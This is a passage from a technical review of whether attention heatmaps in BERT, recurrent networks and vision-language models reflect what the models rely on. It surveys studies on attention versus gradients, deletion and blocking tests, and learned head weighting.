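Kobayashi and colleagues looked for this effect in BERT, a text model with 144 attention heads, using 992 Wikipedia passages. It was strongest for the token that separates two pieces of text. This token often gets very high weights, but its vector tended to be shorter when its weight was higher (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely canceled out. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and vector lengths typically varied by about 22 percent around the average. The weights are therefore most misleading for tokens that already look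 like attention sinks. They also overstate the contribution of common words, because BERT gave rarer words longer vectors, while its weights hardly depended on word frequency.

Including the vectors that the attention weights multiply can also improve agreement. Kobayashi and colleagues used a German-to-English translation model to match each English word with a German one, and compared the matches with reference alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent using the weights alone and 25.0 percent using the length of each vector multiplied by its weight. Some of the apparent disagreement with the reference therefore came from leaving out the vectors.

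A vector's effect on the answer depends on its direction as well as its length. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and a long vector can change the model's state without affecting the answer.

There is also a more basic problem, which is that different weights can produce exactly the same output. Suppose that value vectors consist of a single number, and that the annotator marked patch B:

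| | Value | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Patch B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Patch C | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Output | | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The first map has an AUROC of 0 and the second an AUROC of 1, but later layers receive the same output from both. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that such alternatives generally exist when the input has at least two more tokens than each value vector has entries. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, and a large photo can take up thousands of tokens. The proof doesn't show that the model would ever compute weights other than the ones it did, but it does show that a head's effect on the answer doesn't determine its map.

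### Information moves between positions

A heatmap colors the word or patch at a position, but after the first layer, the vector there also contains information from other positions. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much by measuring how sensitive each of BERT's internal vectors was to each input token, using 408 examples averaging 58 tokens. The token at the same position contributed a median share of 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last.

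Despite these figures, the original word at a position usually remains identifiable from its vector. If all 58 tokens contributed equally, each would have a share of only 1.7 percent. The original token was the largest contributor to about 70 percent of the vectors in the last two layers, and Brunner and colleagues could recover it from 93 percent of the final vectors with a simple linear transformation. But a head that attends to that position may be using information that came from a different word.

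The same thing can happen with images, since many vision encoders let every patch draw on every other patch. Suppose someone asks whether a car is parked legally. The encoder may already have moved information about the street sign into the vectors for the car. A head that attends to the car could then pick up the sign information, and the heatmap would show only the car. If the annotator also marked only the car, agreement would be high, but changing the sign could change the answer.

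Information can also spread from the marked region to the rest of the image. In that case, a map that highlights the background may look wrong even though the model is using the right evidence.

### Other routes to the answer

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the existing vector at each position. This running total, called the residual stream, lets information pass a layer without going through its attention heads. The model predicts its answer from the sum of the starting vector, the outputs of all the heads, and the outputs of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Apart from a final rescaling, the score of each possible answer is a sum of contributions from these same sources.

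For the five-legged dog, the contributions might look like this, with positive numbers favoring "five" and negative numbers favoring "four":

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Head that attends to the five legs | +0.4 |
| All other heads | +0.3 |
| Feed-forward layers | −1.9 |
| Total | −1.2 |

The attention map of the head in the first row matches the annotation perfectly, and the head favors the right answer, but the feed-forward layers outweigh it. For a photo of an ordinary dog, both the head and the feed-forward layers would favor "four", so the model would give the same answer with or without the head.

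The answer can also depend on the right region by a route that the heatmap doesn't show. For the question "What color is the car next to the bus?", an earlier layer might move the car's color into the vector at the word "bus", and a later head could copy it from there to the position that produces the answer. A heatmap over the image tokens would miss this last step because "bus" is part of the question. If another head at the answering position attended to the car, its heatmap would mark the right region, but removing that head might not change the answer, even though the answer depends on the car.

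### Heads that point and heads that write

Two studies from 2026 separate heads that attend to the right place from heads whose output contains useful information. In *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave four vision-language models several photos at once. Only one photo contained, say, a zebra, and the models had to choose the caption that described it, so the relevant region was a whole photo.

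The researchers first checked how often each head gave the right photo the most attention. The best head in each model did so 87 to 92 percent of the time, while the typical head was close to the chance rate of 18 percent. On a different set of questions with ten photos each, one head per model picked the right photo 79 to 84 percent of the time. CLIP, a widely used program for matching images to text, did so 57 percent of the time.

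Park and colleagues tested what each head was passing on by training a small program for each one to identify the right photo among 1,200 candidates using only that head's output. The programs succeeded 47 to 60 percent of the time for the best heads and 8 to 10 percent for typical ones. Heads that do well on the attention test are called "pointer heads" in the study, and those that do well on the output test are called "writer heads." Only 35 to 47 of a model's top 100 pointer heads were also among its top 100 writer heads.

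They then switched off up to 30 heads at a time while the models answered questions such as whether there is a bottle in the photo that contains a sofa. Switching off heads that were on both lists lowered accuracy most consistently, especially with 2 to 20 photos. Switching off heads that only pointed had a smaller and less consistent effect, and switching off heads that only wrote had little more effect than switching off random ones.

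This result supports attention maps from heads that both point and write, because the models do depend on those heads. It is less clear that writing makes the difference, because heads on both lists may also be better at pointing than heads on only one. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure more directly what a head adds to the answer. They gave language models long texts in which one short passage contained the evidence, but the answer wasn't simply a word to copy from the part that matched the question. In one example, a head has to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and help produce the name "Yuki". For each head and position, they compute

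$$\phi=\alpha\,u_y^{\top}W_O v$$

where α is the attention weight, v is the value vector, W_O is the head's output matrix, and u_y is the vector the model uses to score the correct answer y. A positive φ means that what the head takes from this position directly raises the answer's score.

In their illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but has a φ of about zero, while another gives it a weight of 0.08 and has a φ of 1.3. On a heatmap, the first head would look almost four times as important, although nearly all of the contribution comes from the second.

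To rank heads, Gema and colleagues add up φ over the evidence and subtract the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the surrounding text. For comparison, they also rank heads using α in place of φ. This second ranking is in effect a ranking by agreement, with the evidence passage as the annotation. They then disabled the top heads from each ranking by replacing their queries with an average query. The scores below measure how closely the models' wording matched the correct answers, from 0 to 1:

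| Model | Heads disabled | Chosen by contribution | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all its heads enabled, and disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Attention to the evidence was therefore a useful guide to which heads mattered. Disabling heads chosen by contribution lowered the score more than disabling heads chosen by attention in three of the six models. The two methods were about equal in two models, and choosing by attention lowered the score more in Gemma-3-27B. An older method, which selects heads that attend to the exact word the model is about to produce, was much worse on this task. Disabling the 50 heads it ranked highest in Qwen3-8B still left a score of 0.292.

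The answer suffers without the chosen heads because of where in the text their contribution came from, not just because they were chosen for raising the answer's score. Disabling heads that raised the score mainly from other parts of the text had little effect. Disabling the chosen heads also left the models' arithmetic and recall of facts intact, but on two other tests of long texts it reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 and from 0.62 to 0.20.

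### Human-like heads that the model can do without

Less important attention heads can even agree with people more closely than important ones do. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) studied 17 language models on patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. People did the same task while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In every model, the attention of a family of "novelty heads", which attend to the item that appears only once, correlated with people's gaze, at 0.37 on average.

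The researchers then removed heads from Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120:

| 800 heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None removed | 71.5% |
| Novelty heads | 63.5% |
| Random heads | below 50% |
| Heads with the largest measured effect on the answer | 0% |

Removing novelty heads lowered performance less than removing random ones, probably because a random selection includes some heads that the model needs. Another family of heads, which attends to repeated items, correlated negatively with people's gaze in every model. But removing those heads lowered performance by up to 11.2 percentage points more than removing random heads, on average across the models.

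In five of the eight patterns, the item that appears only once is also the answer, so the novelty heads often attended to the answer. The heads with the largest effect on the answer tended to attend to it too, so where a head attends isn't enough to show whether the model needs that head. Other heads may do the same job as the novelty heads and compensate when they are removed. In that case the novelty heads would be useful, but their attention maps would still be a poor guide to what the model needs.

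### The right region and the wrong answer

Real models make mistakes much like the one with the five-legged dog. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as animals with an extra leg or an Adidas logo with an extra stripe. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the original pictures correctly but averaged 17 percent on the altered ones. About three-quarters of their answers to the altered pictures were the ones that memory or the surrounding pattern would suggest. On animals with an extra leg, the models scored 2 percent, while people who saw the pictures for two seconds scored 94 percent. The later GPT-5 averaged 31 percent across all the altered pictures.

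Vo and colleagues also made attention maps for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they showed it an Audi logo with five rings instead of four, its last layer attended strongly to all five, but the model answered "4". They found similar cases with flags, patterned grids and three-legged animals.

These are selected examples without agreement scores. The attention maps may also have been taken at the answer token's own position, where attention is computed too late to affect that answer.

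Two other experiments give better evidence. In the first, a simple classifier trained on the output of vision encoders could count the legs with 95 percent accuracy, so the leg count was available to the rest of the model. A trained classifier can find information that a model never uses, and that is presumably what happened here. In the second, Vo and colleagues removed or changed the background around the objects being counted. The five leading models' accuracy rose from 17 to 38 percent, and the share of answers matching the expected wrong ones fell from 76 to 35 percent.

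An annotator marking the logo's rings would leave out the rest of the car, but the car is part of what leads the model to answer "four". Removing the background may also have made the objects easier to see. However, the large fall in expected wrong answers suggests that the background had been prompting the models to answer from memory.

Telling the five models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy on altered animals only from 2.1 to 2.8 percent. Moondream-2B, a much smaller model that can mark each object with a point, scored 74 percent when the researchers used the number of points as its answer. An answer produced this way has to depend on the marked locations.

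### What people learn from the maps

If attention looks equally sensible whether the model is right or wrong, an attention heatmap won't help people decide when to trust the model. Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, using a model that answers questions about photos. People saw a photo and a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly, with a bonus for accurate predictions. Those who saw no heatmap were right 57.18 percent of the time, compared with 56.87 percent for those who saw one.

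Each group made at least 3,000 predictions, so the difference is uncertain by about 2.5 points in either direction, or more, because several people judged the same photos. The study makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

The model's attention maps matched the human deblurring maps about as well when its answer was wrong (average rank correlation 0.31) as when it was right (0.32). In one case, the model attended to a dump truck but called it a pickup. The maps were therefore a poor guide to whether an answer was correct, but people were still more likely to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted relevant regions.

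The maps weren't very good, because they averaged every head in the last layer and every reading position on a coarse 7-by-7 grid. When Ray and colleagues used only the head that best separated right answers from wrong ones, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.31. The gap was larger but would still be hard to notice on a single heatmap.

Ray and colleagues also trained a separate module to predict where people would look. Its maps correlated with people's at 0.57 for correct answers and 0.54 for wrong ones, a much closer match than the model's own attention. But the module only takes input from the answering model and feeds nothing back, so its maps can't have influenced the answers.

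### Training attention to match people

Researchers can also train the model's own attention to match human annotations, by adding a penalty for disagreement:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{attention}}$$

The first term penalizes wrong answers and the second penalizes attention that differs from the human marks, while λ sets how much the second counts. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, trained recurrent networks this way on restaurant reviews, hateful posts, and pairs of sentences from e-SNLI. Agreement with the human marks rose on all three datasets. Accuracy stayed about the same on the reviews and posts but fell somewhat on the sentence pairs. The researchers attribute the drop to e-SNLI's instruction to annotators not to mark words that both sentences share.

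High agreement after such training is weak evidence that the network relies on the marked words, because the penalty applies only to the attention weights. Suppose the annotator marked only "rug" in "Two children are on a rug". The recurrent layer reads the sentence in both directions before attention is applied, so the vector at "rug" can also contain information about the children. Training can move attention to "rug" while the network still uses the information about the children in that vector. Or the network may have learned to rely on the marked word. Both networks could have the same attention map and the same accuracy, so telling them apart would require changing the words and seeing how the answer responds.

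The same doubt would apply to a factory inspection model trained on outlined scratches. Rewarding agreement can also change something other than attention. In Berger and colleagues' Self-Saliency, the model mostly learned to write about different objects.

Training can raise agreement without using the human marks directly. Nguyen and colleagues also trained attention to follow a simple rule that favored certain nouns, verbs and adjectives. On the restaurant reviews, this worked better than training on the human marks, and the attention agreed with people about as well as the rule did. The rule drew partly on human judgment, because it weighted words by how often annotators had marked them, but it contained no information about how the network reached its answers. Training can also move attention away from inputs that a model still uses.

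Nguyen and colleagues compared networks with one, three and five recurrent layers, and attention matched human annotations less closely in the deeper ones under every training method. They suggest that the extra layers make the vectors at different positions harder for attention to distinguish. In early tests on models like BERT, they also found little hope of getting a plausible attention map from any single layer or head. This may be less of a problem for images, since Kang and colleagues found heads in vision-language models that reliably locate objects.

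Increasing a head's attention to the right image may not help if the head doesn't pass on information from that image, so Park and colleagues instead propose retraining the value and output matrices of heads that already attend to the right image. They haven't tested this yet. If it worked, the heatmap could stay almost the same while the answers came to depend more on the regions it highlights.

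## Testing whether the answer relies on the region

A researcher can test whether an answer relies on a region by changing the attention weights, the input, or the paths that carry information between positions. These experiments test slightly different things, so an attention map can do well on one and badly on another.

### Different weights, same prediction

The dispute over attention as explanation began with the experiments on attention weights that Jain and Wallace (2019) reported in *Attention is not Explanation*. They studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then combined the vectors for all the words with a single layer of attention. The tasks included classifying film reviews and hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about short texts, and comparing pairs of sentences.

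If the weights explain a prediction, Jain and Wallace reasoned, they should match other measures of which words matter. One such measure is the gradient, which estimates how much a small change to a word would change the prediction. Another is leave-one-out, which deletes the word and records the actual change. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the two-class tasks, these are the results for the positive class:

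| | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, network without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes, from discharge summaries | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI stories, two facts needed | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

A tau of 0.37 means the two rankings put about 68 percent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 percent for unrelated rankings. The last column shows results for a simpler network that processes each word separately. Its attention matched gradients much better, which suggests that the recurrent layer causes the weak match in the other networks by mixing information between words before attention combines them.

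Jain and Wallace then kept the word vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights often left the prediction almost unchanged, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many inputs, the search found weights almost as different from the originals as two sets of weights can be. For one negative film review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste" and the replacement highlighted "was", but the network's output was 0.01 with both.

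The main exception was when the network predicted that a patient had diabetes. Changing the weights then usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary revealed the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace concluded that in other cases a heatmap can't show that the network made its prediction because it attended to particular words. They acknowledged that the network might never compute the replacement weights itself.

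### Removing the highest weights

In a narrower test, *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) set an attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the classification changed. Everything before the attention layer stayed the same, so the test showed which vectors mattered to the rest of the network, but not which input words those vectors depended on.

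One of their networks used attention to combine sentences into a summary of the whole text. These are the shares of texts whose classification changed when they removed a single sentence's weight:

| | Highest-weighted sentence | Random other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (ratings) | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon (ratings) | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp (ratings) | 10.4% | 3.4% |

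The highest-weighted sentence mattered more than a random one on every dataset, but removing it still left at least 85 percent of classifications unchanged. Repetition may explain part of this, since a question about sports often mentions sports in several sentences.

Serrano and Smith removed attention weights one after another, starting with the highest, until the classification changed. They compared this order with one based on gradients. In every network that mixed context into its vectors, the gradient order changed the classification with fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Some networks with attention over individual words kept their original classification until a large share of the weights had been removed. Networks that didn't mix context needed far fewer removals, and in those networks the attention order did about as well as the gradient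 order or better.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients but objected to their replacement weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without changing the rest of the network. A typical IMDB review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 numbers and had to preserve only one output, and it isn't surprising that it usually succeeded. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one.

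Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on two-class tasks from the original study. In the simplest, they trained networks that gave every word equal weight. On news articles, this lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If a network barely needs attention, shuffling its attention weights won't change much, so they dropped both news datasets from the later tests.

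Next they trained eight networks from different random starting values to see how much attention weights normally vary. On short film-review sentences, the weights varied little, so Jain and Wallace's replacement weights looked unusual. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between networks, so very different replacement weights were less remarkable.

The third test was whether the weights were useful to another network. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple network that processed each word separately, and combined its outputs using weights from different sources:

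| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent network's weights worked better than equal weights and better than weights the simple network learned for itself. They can't have been arbitrary.

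The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test. It is a complete network, trained to match the original network's predictions while using different attention. Its training minimizes

$$L=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where the first term measures how much the two networks' predictions differ, the second measures how much their attention weights differ, and λ sets the balance. Unlike the earlier search, this has to find one set of parameters that works for all the texts.

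The adversary often matched the original network's performance with very different attention weights. On IMDB, its F1 was 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902, and its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. On the diabetes dataset, with the same λ, using different weights lowered the adversary's F1 to 0.690.

Jain and Wallace were therefore right that a recurrent network can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that ordinary training still produces weights that carry useful information about the words. Their third test, though, is closer to measuring agreement than reliance. It shows that the weights favor words that are informative by themselves, which annotators also tend to mark, but it doesn't show whether the recurrent network depended on those words.

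### What carries over to transformers

The networks in this dispute used attention once, just before the prediction, while a transformer uses many attention heads in every layer. If changing one head's weights leaves a transformer's answer the same, that is weaker evidence about the whole model, because hundreds of other heads still work as before. Changing all the heads is a much bigger intervention.

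Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, repeated the equal-weights test on a recurrent network and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. The first two rows are for tasks that compare a pair of sentences:

| | Recurrent, learned weights | Recurrent, equal weights | DistilBERT, learned weights | DistilBERT, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 66.7% | 65.9% | 77.9% | 59.9% |
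| SNLI | 80.7% | 80.4% | 87.1% | 77.0% |
| IMDB | 87.2% | 87.4% | 89.0% | 87.9% |

DistilBERT needed its learned attention to compare sentences, while the recurrent network hardly needed its attention for any task. So the objection that attention may not affect the answer is much weaker for transformers, at least on tasks like these. But a model can depend heavily on attention even if a particular summary of its weights is a bad guide to which words matter.

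Neely and colleagues also questioned the use of other explanation methods as a reference. They compared five newer ones, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, on 500 texts from each of five datasets. LIME changes the input many times and fits a simple model to the results, while Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the input moves from a blank version to the real one. The average taus were:

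| | Between the five methods | Between attention and the five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.09 | 0.16 |

For DistilBERT, attention (combined across layers with rollout) matched the other methods better than they matched each other. A low correlation with Integrated Gradients is therefore no more evidence against attention than against most of the other methods. Two methods can disagree because one or both are wrong, or because they summarize different aspects of the same computation. High correlation doesn't show that either method is right, since methods built on similar calculations can share errors.

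Leave-one-out is a better reference than most of these methods because it measures how the model's output changes when a word is removed. The low correlations Jain and Wallace found between attention and leave-one-out are therefore more informative than those they found between attention and gradients. However, leave-one-out can understate a word's importance when other words provide the same evidence.

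### Deleting part of the input

A deletion test measures reliance more directly by removing the regions that a map highlights and running the model again. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures of this kind in ERASER. If m(x) is the model's probability for the answer it originally gave to input x, and r is the set of highlighted words, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

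where x∖r is the input without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence when those words are missing. Sufficiency is low if they are enough by themselves, so lower scores are better, despite the name.

Suppose a model is 0.95 confident that a review is negative. The review says that the plot is dull and the jokes fall flat, and two invented maps highlight different words:

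| Highlighted words | Confidence without them | Confidence with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull", "flat" | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| "plot", "jokes" | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The first map does better on both measures. When a map gives every word a score, the tester has to choose how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues delete the top-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent in turn and average the results.

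They applied the measures to networks with a layer of attention at the end, and also scored the maps against human highlights. Here are the results for the five datasets on which the network was built on BERT. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, and the other columns give comprehensiveness:

| | Agreement, attention | Agreement, LIME | Deletion, attention | Deletion, LIME | Deletion, random words |
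|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On the first three datasets, attention agreed with people better than LIME did, but deleting the words LIME picked had a larger effect. The same model, given the same texts, therefore relied more on the words from the method that agreed less with people. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, deleting the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence barely more than deleting random words did.

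The comparison somewhat favors LIME because it finds its words by altering the input and observing the prediction. Gradients lack that advantage but still beat attention on comprehensiveness in all seven ERASER datasets. Attention also had the best agreement on the two datasets missing from the table, but that may be an artifact, because its scores of 0.506 and 0.525 are close to what a common method of drawing the precision-recall curve gives when all words have the same score and very few are relevant.

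### Deletion tests on images

*AnswerMap* (2026) applies a deletion test to current vision-language models and introduces its own map, made without attention weights. To make the map, it cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows the model each band on its own, and asks whether the thing in question is present. The score of each cell in the resulting 8-by-8 grid is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability for its column.

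For each map, the test covers the eight highest-scoring cells with gray, an eighth of the image, and asks the question again. It uses only questions that the model first answered correctly. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B's answer changed on TextVQA, where the answer is text in the photo, and on GQA, which has questions about objects and their relations:

| Region covered | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
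| *AnswerMap*'s own map | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random region | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Random region outside every map's region | 3.3% | 2.7% |

(Occlusion hides one cell at a time and scores it by the effect on the model.)

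On TextVQA, covering the region with the most attention changed more than twice as many answers as covering a random one, so the attention map contained some information about reliance. But it missed most of the evidence found with other maps. On GQA, it did no better than random. Even on GQA questions that weren't yes/no, covering the region chosen using the best attention layer changed 2.2 percent of answers, while covering a random region changed 5.6 percent, so yes/no questions alone don't explain the poor result.

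These results concern fairly crude attention maps. The best layer was chosen from 36 for how well it matched where the model pointed in a separate task, and the maps still included attention sinks. *AnswerMap* also tried picking heads separately for each example, which did no better than chance, but it didn't use localization heads chosen in advance on a large set of images. Multiplying attention by gradients nearly doubled the share of changed answers on TextVQA, so the weights may be more useful when combined with other information.

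*AnswerMap* also reports an AUC of 0.380 for attention and 0.824 for its own map on RefCOCOg, a dataset of photos with descriptions of objects. The model points to the described object, and the AUC is the chance that a map ranks the cell containing that point above a random cell. The scores therefore measure agreement with the model's answer, not with people. Human annotations would probably give similar scores here, because 94.5 percent of Qwen3-VL-4B's points fell on the right object. For the medical model Lingshu-7B, only 46.7 percent did, so a map could match where the model points and still disagree badly with people.

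### Pitfalls of deletion

A random region may cover the evidence by accident, which is probably why the ordinary random control on TextVQA changed 8.2 percent of answers and the one that avoided every map's region changed only 3.3 percent. Attention's region changed 18.8 percent, which is 2.3 times the rate for the ordinary control and 5.7 times the rate for the other. The ordinary control is the fairer test of whether a map beats chance. The control should also be similar in shape to the map's region, since eight scattered squares damage a picture differently from one solid block.

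Some answers change easily whatever is covered. *AnswerMap* tested this with questions about whether an object is in a photo, separating the model's correct "yes" answers from those about objects that weren't there:

| "Yes" answers | Map's region covered | Random region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 41.0% changed | 1.4% changed |
| Object absent | 69.5% changed | 11.2% changed |

Answers that reported an object that wasn't there changed more often when the map's region was covered, but they were also eight times as likely to change when a random region was covered. Without that control, the first result could overstate how much these answers relied on the map's region. Even after subtracting the random rate, the region mattered more for them, perhaps because it contained something that resembled the missing object. A deletion test can find what an answer depends on even if the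 answer is wrong.

Deletion can also create an input the model would never normally receive. On TextVQA, *AnswerMap* picked out questions that the model still answered correctly when the whole image was covered. Covering only the map's region changed 22.0 percent of these answers. The model didn't need that region, so a partly covered photo must sometimes have misled it more than no photo at all. For example, it might have read a different sign that was still visible. Text has the same problem. Deleting "not" from "not good" removes a word the model relied on, but also reverses the phrase's meaning.

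The fill can also affect the result. Gray can look like an answer to a question about color, while blur may leave the color intact. A gray patch in the shape of a banana still shows that there was a banana. On a product photo, a gray patch might look like a defect, so filling the region with normal surface would be a better test. In *AnswerMap*'s experiment, the choice of fill made little difference: blurring the regions changed 54.0 percent of TextVQA answers for its own map and 19.3 percent for attention. A result that holds for two fills is still more convincing than one that depends on a single fill.

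Redundant evidence makes reliance look too low. In the invented film review, "dull" and "flat" might each be enough to keep the model confident:

| Words deleted | Confidence | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | |
| "dull" | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| "flat" | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.50 |

If two words give the model the same evidence, leave-one-out would rate both as unimportant, although together they account for most of the model's confidence. Deleting groups of regions helps, as does testing whether a region is enough by itself to produce the answer. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the same problem with attention heads that do the same job. They also note that setting a head's output to zero can produce activity that never occurs in normal use, so some researchers replace it with the head's average output.

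Finally, the size of the deleted region can decide the result. Deleting more usually changes more answers, so maps should be compared at the same size. If the question is about a short word on a sign, one cell may cover the word, and a map that selects eight of 64 cells can pass the test even if the other seven are irrelevant. If the question is about a bus that fills half the photo, deleting eight cells leaves most of the evidence in place. Repeating the test at several sizes shows whether the highest-scoring cells matter most. Recording probabilities also helps, because confidence can fall from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing the answer.

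### Blocking attention

Another way to test reliance is to leave the image unchanged and block the model's attention to part of it. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this by setting the attention scores for a region's visual tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The weights on those tokens become zero, and the remaining weights grow so that the total is still 1. In the earlier example, "the soup was cold", blocking "soup" would change the other weights from 0.08, 0.13 and 0.21 to 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51.

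They block the region for every later reading position, in all layers and heads of the language model, and measure the effect on each token the model had written:

$$\Delta(t)=\log p(y_t\mid x)-\log p(y_t\mid x\text{ with the region blocked})$$

Both probabilities are conditional on the same preceding text. If blocking a region lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.4, Δ is 0.69. Adding Δ over several tokens gives the effect on a whole phrase or step of reasoning.

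A researcher can also block attention from chosen positions only, which tests a particular path. Suppose the question is "What color is the car next to the bus?" and these are the results, with invented numbers:

| Positions that can't draw on the car | Probability of "red" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Answer position | 0.85 |
| Question words | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.30 |

The car's color can reach the answer position directly or through the question words, and either path alone is nearly enough for the model to answer. Blocking only the answer position's attention to the car would therefore make the answer seem hardly to depend on the car. That experiment tests the path shown in a heatmap, which is usually made from the answer position's attention. Blocking both paths tests whether the answer relies on the car's tokens at all.

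Blocking leaves the photo intact, so there is no fill to choose. However, the vision encoder may already have moved information about the car into the road's tokens. Blocking the car's tokens wouldn't remove that information, but changing the car's pixels would. If changing the pixels affects the answer but blocking the tokens doesn't, the information probably reached the answer through other tokens. Blocking needs control regions too, because the model can behave strangely when it loses tokens it normally uses.

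### Learning which heads to use

Poor results for averaged attention don't mean that the weights contain no information about reliance. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn how much to count each head by checking which heads predict the effects of blocking. The score of a word or sentence s is

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{h}\theta_h\,a_h(s)$$

where a_h(s) is the attention that head h gives to s, averaged over the words of the answer, and θ_h is a learned number for that head. Suppose one head gives two sentences weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging ranks the second sentence first, with 0.45 against 0.35. If the first head has a θ of 1 and the second a θ of 0.1, the first sentence wins by 0.61 to 0.18.

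To learn these numbers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues blocked a random half or so of the input, 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. This required about 64,000 runs of the model, but new answers need no further blocking. They tested the method, called AT2, on models including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. It predicted the effects of blocking better than average attention or gradients did, and about as well as running many blocking experiments on each new answer. It worked even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was quite inaccurate. Numbers learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

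Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to improve the model's answers on HotpotQA, where only two of the supplied passages contain the evidence. They removed the lowest-scoring passages and asked the model again. Its answers improved more than when they selected passages by average attention.

Kang and colleagues extended the approach to vision-language models that write out their reasoning. They group visual tokens into objects and other meaningful regions, then learn one number per head. These are the average results for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on five types of task:

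| Method | Correlation with measured effects | Drop in log-probability, top five regions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 |
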